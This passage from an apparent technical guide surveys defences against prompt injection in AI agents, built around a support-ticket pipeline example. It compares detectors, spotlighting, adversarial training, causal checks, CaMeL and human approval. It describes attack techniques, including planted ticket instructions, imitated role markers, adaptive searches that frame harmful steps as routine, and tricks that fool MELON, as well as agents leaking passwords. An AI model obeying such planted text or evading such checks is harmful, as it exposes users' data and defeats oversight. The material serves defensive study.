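Spotlighting barely reduced the number of successful attacks, but the agent completed more of its ordinary tasks. Yu and colleagues think the added wording helped the model follow the user's request. With Qwen3-32B, which already followed requests well, the agent completed slightly fewer ordinary tasks.

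Spotlighting does even less against text that copies the format of a chat's role markers. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested such an attack on the small open model Qwen3-4B. The attack succeeded 46.2 per cent of the time without a defence and 45.7 per cent with spotlighting. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models judge who is speaking mostly by style.

If the coding agent took the warning literally, it could not follow a customer's steps for reproducing a fault in a ticket, because those steps are also instructions between the markers. It has to treat some instructions there as legitimate, and the visitor's note looks like another step in the same repair. Tenet's agents ran the forged fix even though their system prompts contained a similar warning.

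### Filtering with a detector

A detector is usually a small language model trained on ordinary text and known attacks. It scores each tool result, and the software withholds any result that scores above a threshold. In the comparison by Yu and colleagues, Protect AI's detector stopped most of the attacks, but the agent completed 39 per cent of ordinary tasks, down from 62 per cent.

Some detectors reduce the number of tasks an agent completes, partly because they throw away the whole result. When He, Wang and colleagues attacked Qwen3-4B with imitated role markers, the detector PromptGuard cut attack success to 0.2 per cent. But the agent completed only 16 per cent of its users' tasks, compared with 32 per cent with no defence, because the discarded text also held the data it needed.

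#### Why tickets are hard to filter

Suppose an honest customer runs the company's export from a script and reports an error. He pastes in the command he typed and the error output, which includes an instruction to reinstall a component and try again. He also asks the team to restart the nightly job before Friday. His report contains commands, imperative sentences and a request for action, as do the dishonest visitor's ticket and the attacks a detector is trained on.

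The difference between a genuine ticket and a hostile one lies in what the requested step would do, so the wording alone doesn't reliably distinguish them. Reinstalling a component could be a sensible repair or the way an attacker gets his own code onto the machine. A stricter threshold would catch more hostile tickets, but it would also discard more genuine reports like this customer's.

#### A base-rate example

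Hostile tickets are also rare, so most of the tickets that even a good detector flags are honest. Suppose the company receives 10,000 tickets, of which 10 are hostile, and its detector catches 95 per cent of hostile tickets (its *recall*) and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest ones. It would flag about 10 hostile tickets and 100 honest ones.

| | Hostile | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9.5 | 99.9 | about 110 |
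| Passed | 0.5 | 9,890.1 | about 9,890 |
| All tickets | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

About 100 of the 110 flagged tickets are innocent. If h is the share of tickets that are hostile, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of flagged tickets that are hostile = rh / (rh + f(1 − h))

which is about 9 per cent here. If the software deletes whatever the detector flags, the company loses 100 genuine reports to stop nine or ten attacks. If an employee reads the flagged tickets instead, she will see more than ten honest ones for each attack and may start approving them without much thought. There is also a 40 per cent chance that at least one of the ten hostile tickets passes unflagged.

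Catching every hostile ticket would hardly help her, since 100 of the flagged tickets would still be innocent. If the false alarm rate fell to 0.1 per cent, about half of the flagged tickets would be hostile, but that rate is hard to achieve with text as varied as bug reports.

### Keeping only the expected fields

The parser built by Yu and colleagues doesn't try to recognise an attack. It starts from the observation that a tool usually returns more than the agent needs, and it works in three steps:

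1. Before a tool call, a model states what data it expects, in what format and within what limits. A date might have to follow a fixed pattern, for example.
2. When the result arrives, the model copies out only the data that fit this description.
3. A separate check handles long passages of text. It shows the passage to a model and watches whether the model tries to call a tool. If it does, the software rejects the passage or has the model delete the parts that prompted the call.

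On gpt-oss-120b, the full method cut attack success from 26 to 0.5 per cent, but it also cut completion of ordinary tasks from 62 to 48 per cent. On Qwen3-32B, attack success fell from 30 to 0.1 per cent and task completion from 84 to 45 per cent.

The company could safely use this for parts of a ticket such as a version number or a date, which leave little room for an instruction. But the coding agent mainly needs the customer's description of the fault, which is free text and would go to the third step. That step removes whatever prompts a model to use a tool, and in a bug report this includes the steps for reproducing the bug. The third step alone reduced Qwen3-32B's completion of ordinary tasks from 84 to 42 per cent, while extraction alone reduced it to 64 per cent. Yu and colleagues found that a model that reasons more is more likely to mistake normal data for a trigger and delete it.

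The parser also misses an attack that only changes a value. If a user asks the agent to pay a doctor, a planted contact entry can supply the attacker's email address instead. The address has the right format and the agent calls no unexpected tool, so the parser accepts it. A ticket that names the wrong package for a repair would work the same way. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They also tested their parser only against fixed attacks.

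### Training the model to resist

A developer can also train the model itself to resist planted instructions. In *instruction hierarchy* training, which OpenAI researchers described in 2024, the developer trains the model on conflicting instructions so that it learns to rank them by role, with tool results last. In *adversarial training*, the developer plants instructions in tool results and adjusts the model until it ignores them and still finishes the user's task.

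There are several ways to make the adjustment. One is to record what the model does with clean data and train it to copy those actions when the same data contain an attack. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts the task and receives a reward. The reward can be as simple as

reward = U × (1 − A)

where U is 1 if the agent completed the user's task and A is 1 if it carried out the attacker's. Refusing to do anything earns nothing, which discourages the agent from giving up whenever the data look suspicious. But an agent that ignored the attack and then stopped too early gets the same zero as one that obeyed the attacker, so the reward doesn't show it which step went wrong.

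SecOPD, a method from 2026, trains the model on its own attempts with guidance from a teacher model that sees a clean copy of the data. When He, Wang and colleagues tested it on Qwen3.6-27B, the average success rate of five fixed attacks fell from 17.7 to 0.5 per cent, while the completion rate for ordinary tasks fell from 93.8 to 84.5 per cent. They also tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which has instruction hierarchy training built in, and the same five attacks succeeded 47.3 per cent of the time. The training was far from enough to stop the attacks, but the result doesn't show how much it helped, because there is no version of the model without it for comparison.

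Even a perfect ranking fails when the software gives the wrong source, as Cline's workflow did by pasting issue titles into the agent's prompt.

### Checking what caused an action

The newest of these methods looks at the agent's proposed action and asks whether the user's request or the outside text brought it about. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, define the influence of the outside text on a tool call c as

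CE(c) = log p(c) − log p₀(c)

p(c) is the probability that the agent proposes call c after reading the tool results as they are, and p₀(c) is the probability that it would do so if the results could still supply facts but could not steer it. The two are compared by subtracting ln p₀(c) from ln p(c). If the coding agent's search for the export function has p(c) = 0.90 and p₀(c) = 0.85, the difference is about 0.06, so the request to repair exports probably explains the search. If sending the password has p(c) = 0.90 and p₀(c) = 0.01, the difference is about 4.5, and the ticket explains the call.

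Commercial models don't reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard tests whether the call survives a second run:

1. The agent proposes a tool call, which the software holds back.
2. A model rewrites the tool results to weaken their pull. It turns structured data into plain sentences, changes "you should" into "the text says", and tones down claims that a step is necessary.
3. The agent repeats the step with the same history of actions but with the rewritten results.
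4. If the same call appears again, the software runs it. If the agent proposes the same tool with different details, a second model judges whether the original call fits the user's request. If the tool doesn't appear at all, the software blocks the call and tells the agent to return to its task.

The rewritten text serves only for the check. The agent works from the original, because rewriting can lose details it needs.

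In tests on four models, AttriGuard stopped every fixed attack, but it reduced task completion by about 3 per cent and used roughly twice the usual number of tokens. One of the models was Llama 3.3 70B. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that AgentDojo's standard attack succeeds on that model about 35 per cent of the time without a defence.

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to planted text that takes effect several steps after the agent reads it. Each time a tool returns data, AgentSentry saves the agent's state and reruns the next step in four versions that vary the user's request and the outside data, without carrying out any of the actions. It combines the results over several neighbouring steps. If the outside data seem to be controlling the agent, AgentSentry removes the instructions from them, has the agent revise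 its action and lets the work continue.

No attacks succeeded against AgentSentry on AgentDojo, where the strongest rival defence for each model let through an average of 1.5 to 7.3 per cent of attacks. Agents using AgentSentry completed 76.1 per cent of user tasks under attack, 1.8 to 7.6 percentage points more than with those rivals. It raised false alarms on 2.1 to 5.2 per cent of clean runs. A false alarm does less harm here than with a detector, since the agent loses only some wording and can carry on.

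#### When the user has asked the agent to obey the ticket

These checks depend on a difference between what the user asked for and what the outside text asks for, which is less clear in a ticket pipeline. He, Zhu and colleagues exclude cases in which the user lets outside text fully decide the harmful action, such as a request to complete the to-do list in a file that an attacker can edit. They removed 62 of AgentDojo's 944 attack cases for this and a related reason.

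The coding agent's standing request is in effect "fix what this ticket describes". Sending a password to an outside address goes well beyond a repair, so the check could still catch it. But the visitor might instead ask the company to remove a size limit on exports that protects its server. In the second run, the agent would read that the text says the limit should be removed, and it would probably propose the same change because the company did tell it to carry out tickets.

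### Attacks revised against the defence

Most of the results so far come from fixed attacks, which developers can study while they build a defence. A real attacker can study the defence and adapt to it. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences and revised their attacks against each one. The original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

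In every attack, the attacker repeatedly proposed candidate texts, scored how close each came to working, and used the best to write the next batch. In the search version, one model rewrote earlier attempts and another scored them from 1 to 10, for up to 800 tries per scenario. Other versions used reinforcement learning or, where the model's internals were available, calculated which words to change. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes.

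The table shows results of the search on AgentDojo scenarios. MELON, in the last row, is a forerunner of the causal checks. It runs the agent a second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request, and raises an alarm if the agent proposes the same tool calls.

| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Revised attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Revised attack, GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed, no attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
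|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, but the search succeeded against the undefended model in three quarters of the scenarios. PIGuard was the most effective defence on Gemini, but it nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed. This drop depends heavily on the set-up, since He, Wang and colleagues found that the same detector did not reduce Qwen3-4B's performance on clean tasks.

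The other five defences did no better. The attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign, a form of adversarial training, rose from a reported 2 per cent to 96 per cent. Attacks on StruQ, an earlier method of that kind, and on Data Sentinel, which hides a test phrase from the attacker, worked in every case tried. The last two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, protect against harmful requests from users themselves, and attacks on them succeeded at least 96 per cent of the time.

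The successful texts rarely looked like attacks. Many presented the harmful step as a routine step before the user's task, such as a log entry required by company policy. Repeating the user's request doesn't help against this, because the harmful step is presented as part of fulfilling it. A detector can't flag such a text without also flagging many ordinary notices. Against MELON, the search found texts that told the agent to act normally if its task was only to summarise, so the second run looked innocent.

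#### How much of this applies to a feedback form

These attackers could see the agent's output after every try and, in tests of detectors, the detector's confidence score. The dishonest visitor sees only the triage agent's public comments. But several of these detectors are free to download, so he could test his wording on his own computer until it passed.

The defences did slow the search down. Where it succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of tries before the first success rose from 13 without a defence to 46 with PIGuard. Against GPT-5 Mini, it rose from 58 without a defence to 110 with MELON. An attacker with a script can easily make a few dozen more attempts.

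Human participants also beat every defence they faced. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both humans and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent of them. In the scenario used to test spotlighting, human attempts succeeded at a higher rate with the defence than without it on four of six models. This gives no sign that markers reliably hinder attackers, but it doesn't show that markers help them either, because participants varied in skill and this was a single scenario.

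### Replies from later work

Defenders have since begun to test against attackers who adapt. He, Zhu and colleagues adapted the search from *The Attacker Moves Second* to attack AttriGuard, using full knowledge of the defence. The attack succeeded 6.6 per cent of the time on Gemini 2.5, compared with 29.5 to 82.0 per cent against the other defences they tested the same way. AttriGuard keeps the user's request in its second run, so the trick that defeated MELON doesn't directly apply. He, Zhu and colleagues don't claim their method is provably secure, and nobody outside the team has yet reported an attempt to break it.

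#### More attacks, weaker protection

In adversarial training, developers often collect attacks with an automated tool and train the model on all the ones that worked. This suggests that a tool that finds more attacks should produce a safer model. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tested this with two published tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks from AgentDyn. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69 per cent of the tasks and collected 7,132 attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33 per cent and collected 4,282.

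They trained two models on each collection, using either reinforcement learning or copying from clean runs. They then tried three unfamiliar attacks on 40 AgentDojo tasks. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful attack hijacked. The last column is for attacks collected by PIPETTE, the researchers' own system.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's larger collection | PIPETTE's attacks |
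|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, copying | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, copying | 6 | 8 | 2 |

The larger collection gave weaker protection in three of the four tests, but the gap was wide only in the first, and the others differed by one or two tasks. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* reports that the researchers chose tasks on which simple attacks had already succeeded against the unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the counts cover known weak spots. The results show that more attacks do not always improve protection, but they are too limited to show that more attacks usually weaken it.

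PIPETTE's collection was the largest and protected best, so size can't be the cause. He, Wang and colleagues blame repetition. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete, it gets more reward by rewording the trick than by looking for another. Both tools reward variety, but they measure it by wording, and RL-Hammer met this requirement by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. PIPETTE instead sorts successful attacks by technique and gives its attacker extra reward for one that existing techniques don't explain. A language model makes these judgments, and the researchers haven't checked them against people's.

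PIPETTE also trains the agent to look for instructions in each tool result and to check that every planned action serves the user's request. After this training, the stronger of two adaptive searches succeeded against Qwen3.6-27B on 5 per cent of the 40 tasks, down from 70 per cent, and against gpt-oss-20b on 10 per cent, down from 92.5 per cent. Both models' completion rates on ordinary tasks fell by about one percentage point.

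These attackers were much weaker than those of Nasr and colleagues. They used a model with 4 billion parameters and had about 250 tries per task, whereas the earlier search used Gemini 2.5 Pro and had up to 800. Results for Meta-SecAlign show how much this may matter. The stronger search broke its 70-billion-parameter version in 96 per cent of cases, while the weaker one broke an 8-billion-parameter version in only 12.5 per cent. However, the small model was hijacked in only 17.5 per cent of cases even without the defence. PIPETTE's low rates therefore don't yet show that it would withstand the stronger attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

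### What these defences are good for

A defence of this kind makes each attempt less likely to work. If it cuts an attacker's success rate to a tenth, the attacker needs about ten times as many messages for the same chance of getting through. This helps meaningfully against text that wasn't aimed at the company in particular, including most of what an agent reads on the open web, because whoever wrote it won't come back with a better version.

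Against an attacker who keeps trying, the detector's benefit depends on whether the company uses the extra time it provides. Suppose the detector still catches 95 per cent of his messages. He would need to send about 14 to have an even chance of getting one through, and by then the detector would probably have flagged a dozen or more from the same form. Only one honest message in a hundred sets off an alarm, so a cluster like this would stand out even though a single alarm means little. The company could then close the form for a while or hold back new tickets. The detector is therefore more useful for alerting the company than for deleting tickets automatically, although an attacker who has tested his messages on his own copy may never set it off.

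A company choosing such a product can ask for better evidence than the number of attacks a vendor has collected. Help Net Security suggests asking how many distinct techniques the tests covered, how the agent performed against an attacker who could make hundreds of attempts, and how often it still finished its job. For a ticket pipeline, the company should also ask what share of genuine bug reports the defence blocks or damages, which AgentDojo's office and banking tasks don't measure.

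Even good answers to these questions would show only how rarely an attack succeeds. The coding agent in the example still has a database password and an internet connection, and the visitor needs only one message to succeed.

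## Defences that limit what untrusted text can cause

If the visitor's message gets past every filter and the coding agent tries to do what it says, the damage depends on what the agent is able to do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, defines an agent's *maximum completed effect* as the most serious outcome it can produce before an independent person or system has to make another decision. In the example pipeline, the worst the triage agent can do is publish private source code. The worst the coding agent can do is send the test database's password to a stranger, which can happen before the engineer's review.

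The traditional remedy is *least privilege*, which means giving a program only the access its job requires. OpenAI recommends short-lived credentials tied to a single task, and checks placed as close as possible to what they protect. It also points out that approving a familiar service does not mean approving everything the service can do, since searching tickets is much less risky than sending messages to outsiders. Deciding what access to remove is difficult because the company gave each agent its permissions for a reason.

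### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple test. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent that works unsupervised should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside

The rule is based partly on the lethal trifecta. If a job needs all three properties, Meta wants the agent supervised, either by a person or through another reliable check.

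The triage agent has all three, so the company would have to remove one.

| Property removed | Change to the triage agent | What the company loses |
|---|---|---|
| A | It reads only tickets written by employees | Triage of customers' complaints, which is the agent's job |
| B | It can't read the private code or documents | A check on whether the reported bug is real |
| C | An employee approves each comment and label | Replies and repairs overnight |

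Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule but objected to Meta's diagram, which marked every pair of properties as "safe". An agent with A and C can still do harm without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers every sensitive system, so an agent without it can change only things that don't matter, for example inside a sandbox. Meta also changed the diagram's label from "safe" to "lower risk".

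Ayzenberg's reply makes the rule consistent, but a developer now has to decide correctly which systems are sensitive. For example, the ticket label "ready" starts the coding agent, but a developer could forget this and treat ticket labels as harmless.

The rule also applies to each session separately, and Meta treats a new session with an empty context as a fresh start. In a ticket pipeline, a new session that opens the same ticket reads the stranger's text again. The company could also have one agent read the ticket and the private code, then pass a note to a second agent that posts comments. If the company counted the note as trusted, each agent would have only two of the rule's properties, but private code could still end up in a public comment.

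Meta doesn't present the rule as sufficient, and it concedes that some useful agents fit it badly, such as background processes where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective. A pipeline that repairs bugs overnight is one example.

### One model plans, another reads

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing an agent's work between two models. A *privileged* model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never receives outside text. A *quarantined* model processes the outside text but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answers under names such as "summary 1". The privileged model can then have the software display "summary 1" to the user without itself receiving the summary's text.

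Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a gap in this design. Willison (2025) explains it with their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting, and the quarantined model extracts Bob's address from the meeting notes. If an attacker can write in the notes, that model may return the attacker's address instead. The document then goes to the wrong person, even though the privileged model's plan hasn't changed.

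This attack changes the details of a tool call that the task needs, so He, Zhu and colleagues call it a *data-flow* attack. A *control-flow* attack adds a tool call that the task doesn't need. Separating the two models prevents control-flow attacks, but preventing data-flow attacks requires a further check on the data.

### CaMeL on one ticket

Debenedetti and colleagues added that check in CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"), presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). The privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. An *interpreter*, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and makes the tool calls. It labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy to determine whether the call may go ahead. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes these policies as functions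 that take the call, its arguments and their labels, and return "allow" or "deny".

Suppose the company's triage agent works this way when the dishonest visitor's ticket arrives. The privileged model sees only the ticket's number and the company's standing instructions. It writes a plan with these steps:

| Step in the plan | Result | Where the result came from | Who may read it | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
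| 1. Fetch the ticket | The visitor's message | Public form | Anyone | Allow |
| 2. Quarantined model names the feature concerned | One name from a fixed list | Public form | Anyone | No tool call |
| 3. Search the code for that feature | Source files | Private code, public form | Employees | Allow |
| 4. Quarantined model chooses a label | One of five labels | Private code, public form | Employees | No tool call |
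| 5. Set that label on this ticket | A changed ticket | Step 4 | Anyone | Allow, as an exception |
| 6. Quarantined model drafts a reply | A paragraph of text | Private code, public form | Employees | No tool call |
| 7. Post the reply in public | A public comment | Step 6 | Anyone | Deny, or ask an employee |

The fourth column follows a simple rule. If the software makes a value z from x and y, then

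readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

where ∩ means "those in both groups". Anyone may read the visitor's message, but only employees may read the code, so only employees may read a reply based on both. The policy therefore stops the public comment without having to recognise an attack or find any code in the text.

The visitor's note reaches only the quarantined model, which has no tools. The note can influence the feature name, the label and the wording of the reply, but it can't add a step to the plan, and none of the plan's steps reads a password or contacts an outside address.

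The same policy would also block a harmless reply to an honest customer. The company could avoid this by drafting replies from the ticket alone, but it would then have to leave out whether the code confirms the bug. The label in step 5 also depends on private code, so it needs an exception too. Someone has to write these policies and exceptions and keep them up to date, which Debenedetti and colleagues list among CaMeL's limitations.

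The split also benefits privacy. Reading a ticket is easier than planning, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the company's own computers. The provider of the privileged model would then never receive the customers' messages.

Costa and colleagues described a system called FIDES in 2025. In their survey, Wang, Zhang and colleagues class FIDES and CaMeL as information-flow defences, which track where untrusted data goes. They list CaMeL as peer-reviewed and FIDES as an unreviewed preprint, and they advise more caution about conclusions in this area than in better-reviewed ones.

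### What CaMeL costs

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark", and two other teams also found an attack success rate of zero on that benchmark. However, agents completed considerably fewer tasks with CaMeL. *AgentSys* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini completed 63.5 per cent of ordinary tasks without a defence and 30.0 per cent with CaMeL. He, Zhu and colleagues report that task completion fell by about 20 per cent and that CaMeL used five times the usual number of tokens. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL much slower than defences that only filter text or add warnings.

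All three teams were promoting their own defences and had little reason to make CaMeL perform as well as it could. But a fourth team, which includes one of CaMeL's designers, found a similar loss. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about managing industrial equipment, in which one agent delegates work to four others. CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

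Most of the failures occurred because the model had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that finds something unexpected can make another tool call, but a CaMeL agent can follow only the paths in its program. In some runs, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for different ones. The plan continued with the wrong data because it had no step to check for this.

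This would hinder the coding agent more than the triage agent, because triage follows much the same steps for every ticket, while the next step in programming often depends on what just failed. Zhao, Li and colleagues go further and call CaMeL incompatible with open-ended agents that choose their tool calls as they go.

### When one agent hands text to another

CaMeL protects a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed what can go wrong when several protected agents work together. They built a system of three CaMeL agents and asked it to send a colleague called Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack:

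1. A database agent fetched the applicants' records, which contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address.
2. A coordinating agent had its quarantined model summarise the records.
3. The coordinating agent put the summary in a message to a notification agent, asking it to send the summary to Julie.
4. The notification agent's privileged model read the whole message as a request from its user. It wrote a plan that sent the summary to Julie and also emailed it to the attacker.

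The first two agents followed the same plans they would have followed without the attack. The third went wrong because its "user" was another agent, whose message contained a stranger's words. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*. They also prove that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, any such hierarchy with more than one agent and a source of untrusted data will have at least one possible request that lets the data alter an agent's plan, though not every request is necessarily dangerous.

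Multi-CaMeL splits each message between agents into an instruction and attached values. The receiving agent's privileged model gets only the instruction. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the attached values keep their labels.

The researchers tested this on a version of AgentDojo in which several agents share each job, with 949 attack cases per model.

| Model | Attack success, no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
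|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Every attack that got past CaMeL in the individual agents was a case of boundary laundering. Multi-CaMeL stopped these attacks and lowered the share of tasks completed on AssetOpsBench by only another 3.2 percentage points. The attacks were fixed in advance, so the zero success rates matter less than the reasoning behind the design. The experiments also ran CaMeL without any policies, so they tested whether an attacker could add steps to a plan, but not whether an attacker could misuse the steps already in it.

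CaMeL's implementation also has a known weakness, which Multi-CaMeL inherits. The interpreter can lose track of a dependency when outside text determines which branch of a program runs, so a value may wrongly keep a trusted label.

The same thing can happen in the example pipeline, even though its agents pass text through tickets instead of direct messages. If the coding agent's privileged model read the ticket as its task, the visitor's note would be part of the user's request. Under the multi-CaMeL design, the privileged model would read only "repair the fault in the attached report", and a quarantined model would read the report and write the new code.

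Even then, the plan would have to include a step that runs the tests, and the tests run the new code. A hostile instruction could be written into that code and run without adding a step to the plan. Fixing the sequence of tool calls doesn't help if one of the tools runs whatever text it receives, so the coding agent also needs limits on the machine itself.

### Rules checked at every call

ClawGuard, the system built by Zhao, Li and colleagues, leaves the ordinary agent loop in place and checks each tool call against a list of rules. Before the agent reads anything from outside, a model derives rules for the task from the user's request, and the user confirms them once. The software adds these to a standing set of rules. It then examines the command, the files and the network addresses in each call:

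- If any of them is on the forbidden list, the software blocks the call.
- If none is forbidden but at least one is on neither list, the software asks the user.
- If all of them are on the permitted list, the call goes ahead.

ClawGuard also asks about commands that look disguised, and it removes recognisable passwords and keys from text going into or out of a tool.

In tests on five models, the defence stopped all attacks in AgentDojo and two similar benchmarks, where the undefended models had already resisted at least 92.78 per cent. It stopped a smaller share of attacks that used poisoned tool descriptions and agent skills. In SkillInject, a benchmark of hostile skills, the share of attacks stopped rose from 56.67 to 86.67 per cent with the defence, so more than one in eight still worked.

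Rules of this kind would suit the coding agent better than a fixed plan. A request to an unknown address would be on neither list, so the software would stop and ask. Nobody is there to answer overnight, so the company would have to forbid every unclear case and accept some unfinished repairs. It would also have to derive the rules from its own standing instructions, because an attacker could influence rules derived from the ticket. A permitted address could still be harmful, since anyone can publish a package on a public registry, as the Cline attack showed.

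*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that limits on actions hold up better than filters when attackers adapt. Its automated attacker received feedback only on whether each attempt had worked. It got through four of five defences that had kept the success rate of fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini close to zero. The exception was Progent, which restricts tool calls to those that fit the user's request. PIGuard, a detector that had blocked every fixed attack, let through 28.0 per cent of the adaptive ones. This is a single result on an older model, and the attacker wasn't told which defence it faced, so one with that information might do better.

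### When the ticket has to decide

Ma and colleagues also sorted users' requests by how much they leave to outside text:

| What the user specifies | Example in the pipeline |
|---|---|
| The action and all its details | Add the label "bug" to this ticket |
| The action, with details taken from the text | Choose one of five labels for this ticket |
| No particular action | Do whatever this ticket asks |

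Attacks succeeded far more often when the user's request didn't specify which actions to take. Defences that limit actions depend on this information.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a paper recommended by Willison (2025), proposes building agents that can't solve arbitrary tasks as a general defence. The company could therefore ask an agent to choose one of five labels for a ticket, rather than to deal with the ticket, and have ordinary software apply the label.

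A visitor who writes a hostile ticket can still choose its label. No policy can prevent this, because the label is supposed to depend on the ticket's content. The visitor can get his feature request marked "ready" or make a trivial complaint look urgent. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe a related effect, *branch steering*, in which untrusted text determines which of a plan's existing paths the agent follows. For example, if a plan calls for waking an engineer when a ticket reports a security hole, anyone can wake the engineer by reporting one.

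Isolation limits this harm to the options on the list, so the company should consider, for each option, what would happen if a stranger chose it. It should also have software set which ticket the label applies to. Otherwise the visitor could relabel other customers' tickets. Google's example workflow for triaging issues had this flaw.

Labels can leak a little data if the model that chooses them also reads private code and the public can see the result. A choice among five labels reveals at most log₂ 5 bits, or about 2.3, per ticket. An attacker who could control the choice perfectly would need at least 56 tickets to extract a 128-bit key, whereas a single free-text comment could reveal the whole key. The company could prevent this leak by choosing labels without looking at the code, but it would mark more reports of nonexistent bugs as "ready".

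### Asking a person

All these designs leave some decisions to a person. Requiring approval has stopped attacks that models did not. In Zenity Labs' second test of Cursor, only the wait for approval kept the credentials from being sent out. But Invariant Labs noted that many Claude Desktop users turn approval requests off.

Debenedetti and colleagues warn of *user fatigue*, in which people who face constant approval requests start agreeing to everything. Willison says this can happen even to experts, and mentions that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing message while jet-lagged. Meta says its own rule can fail if, for example, a user blindly confirms a warning. These plausible arguments and single cases don't establish how often a reviewer catches a malicious request, so a company can't assume that approval works nearly every time.

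If an employee spends half a minute reviewing each comment the triage agent drafts, 10,000 tickets would take her about 83 hours, and nearly all of those tickets would be from honest customers. If only replies that drew on private code needed her approval, and these were a tenth of the total, she would need a little over eight hours. Labels like CaMeL's can make approval more practical because they show which replies need attention.

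OpenAI recommends that approval requests show the proposed effect, the resource it touches and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. The employee can judge "Publish this paragraph, which draws on two private files, on a public page?" much more easily than "Allow the issue tracker?" She should read the exact text that the software will post, because a summary written by the model might leave out the stolen part.

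The software must also prompt the user at the right moment. In October 2025, Willison tried a "watch mode" in OpenAI's Atlas browser, which was supposed to make users supervise the agent on sensitive sites. It didn't switch on when he used GitHub or an online bank.

### The pipeline, rebuilt

The company can now change its pipeline so that a followed instruction does less damage. Each change removes something useful.

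| Change | Attack path it closes | Useful function it costs |
|---|---|---|
| The triage agent can set one label from a fixed list, on the current ticket only, and nothing else takes effect without approval | A planted recommendation reaches the coding agent under a company account | The triage agent's written diagnosis, so the coding agent has to search the code again |
| The triage agent can read only the code of the ticket's own product | Theft of internal documents and other products' code | Clues kept elsewhere, such as the engineer's note about an earlier calendar bug |
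| Public comments wait for an employee | Private code appears in a public comment | Immediate replies to customers |
| The coding agent has no shell and no internet connection | It installs an attacker's package or sends data out | Trying out commands, adding new packages and reading current documentation |
| Software passes on the source of each piece of text, as far as the coding agent and the engineer | A stranger's words pass for the company's instructions | Time to build it, and some good advice from customers that the agent now discounts |
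| Each part gets its own short-lived credentials, and the database password moves to another machine | Theft of the password, or use of one stolen credential elsewhere | Database tests during the repair |

The second change works only if the ticket's text doesn't determine which product the ticket belongs to. The company can put a separate form on each product's website and have the software record which form the visitor used.

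Removing the shell takes some care because the coding agent still needs to test its work. It can edit files and ask a separate machine to run the usual tests, but those tests run code the agent has just written. The test machine therefore needs to be as restricted as the agent, with no internet connection, no passwords and only invented data. The company can delete the machine after each run. Tests that need the real test database wait until an engineer has read the change, so some failures appear a day later than before.

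Short-lived credentials help when a company fails to revoke them. OpenAI notes that stopping an agent doesn't cancel the credentials it has already received. The npm token that Cline failed to revoke would have been useless to the intruder if it had expired after an hour.

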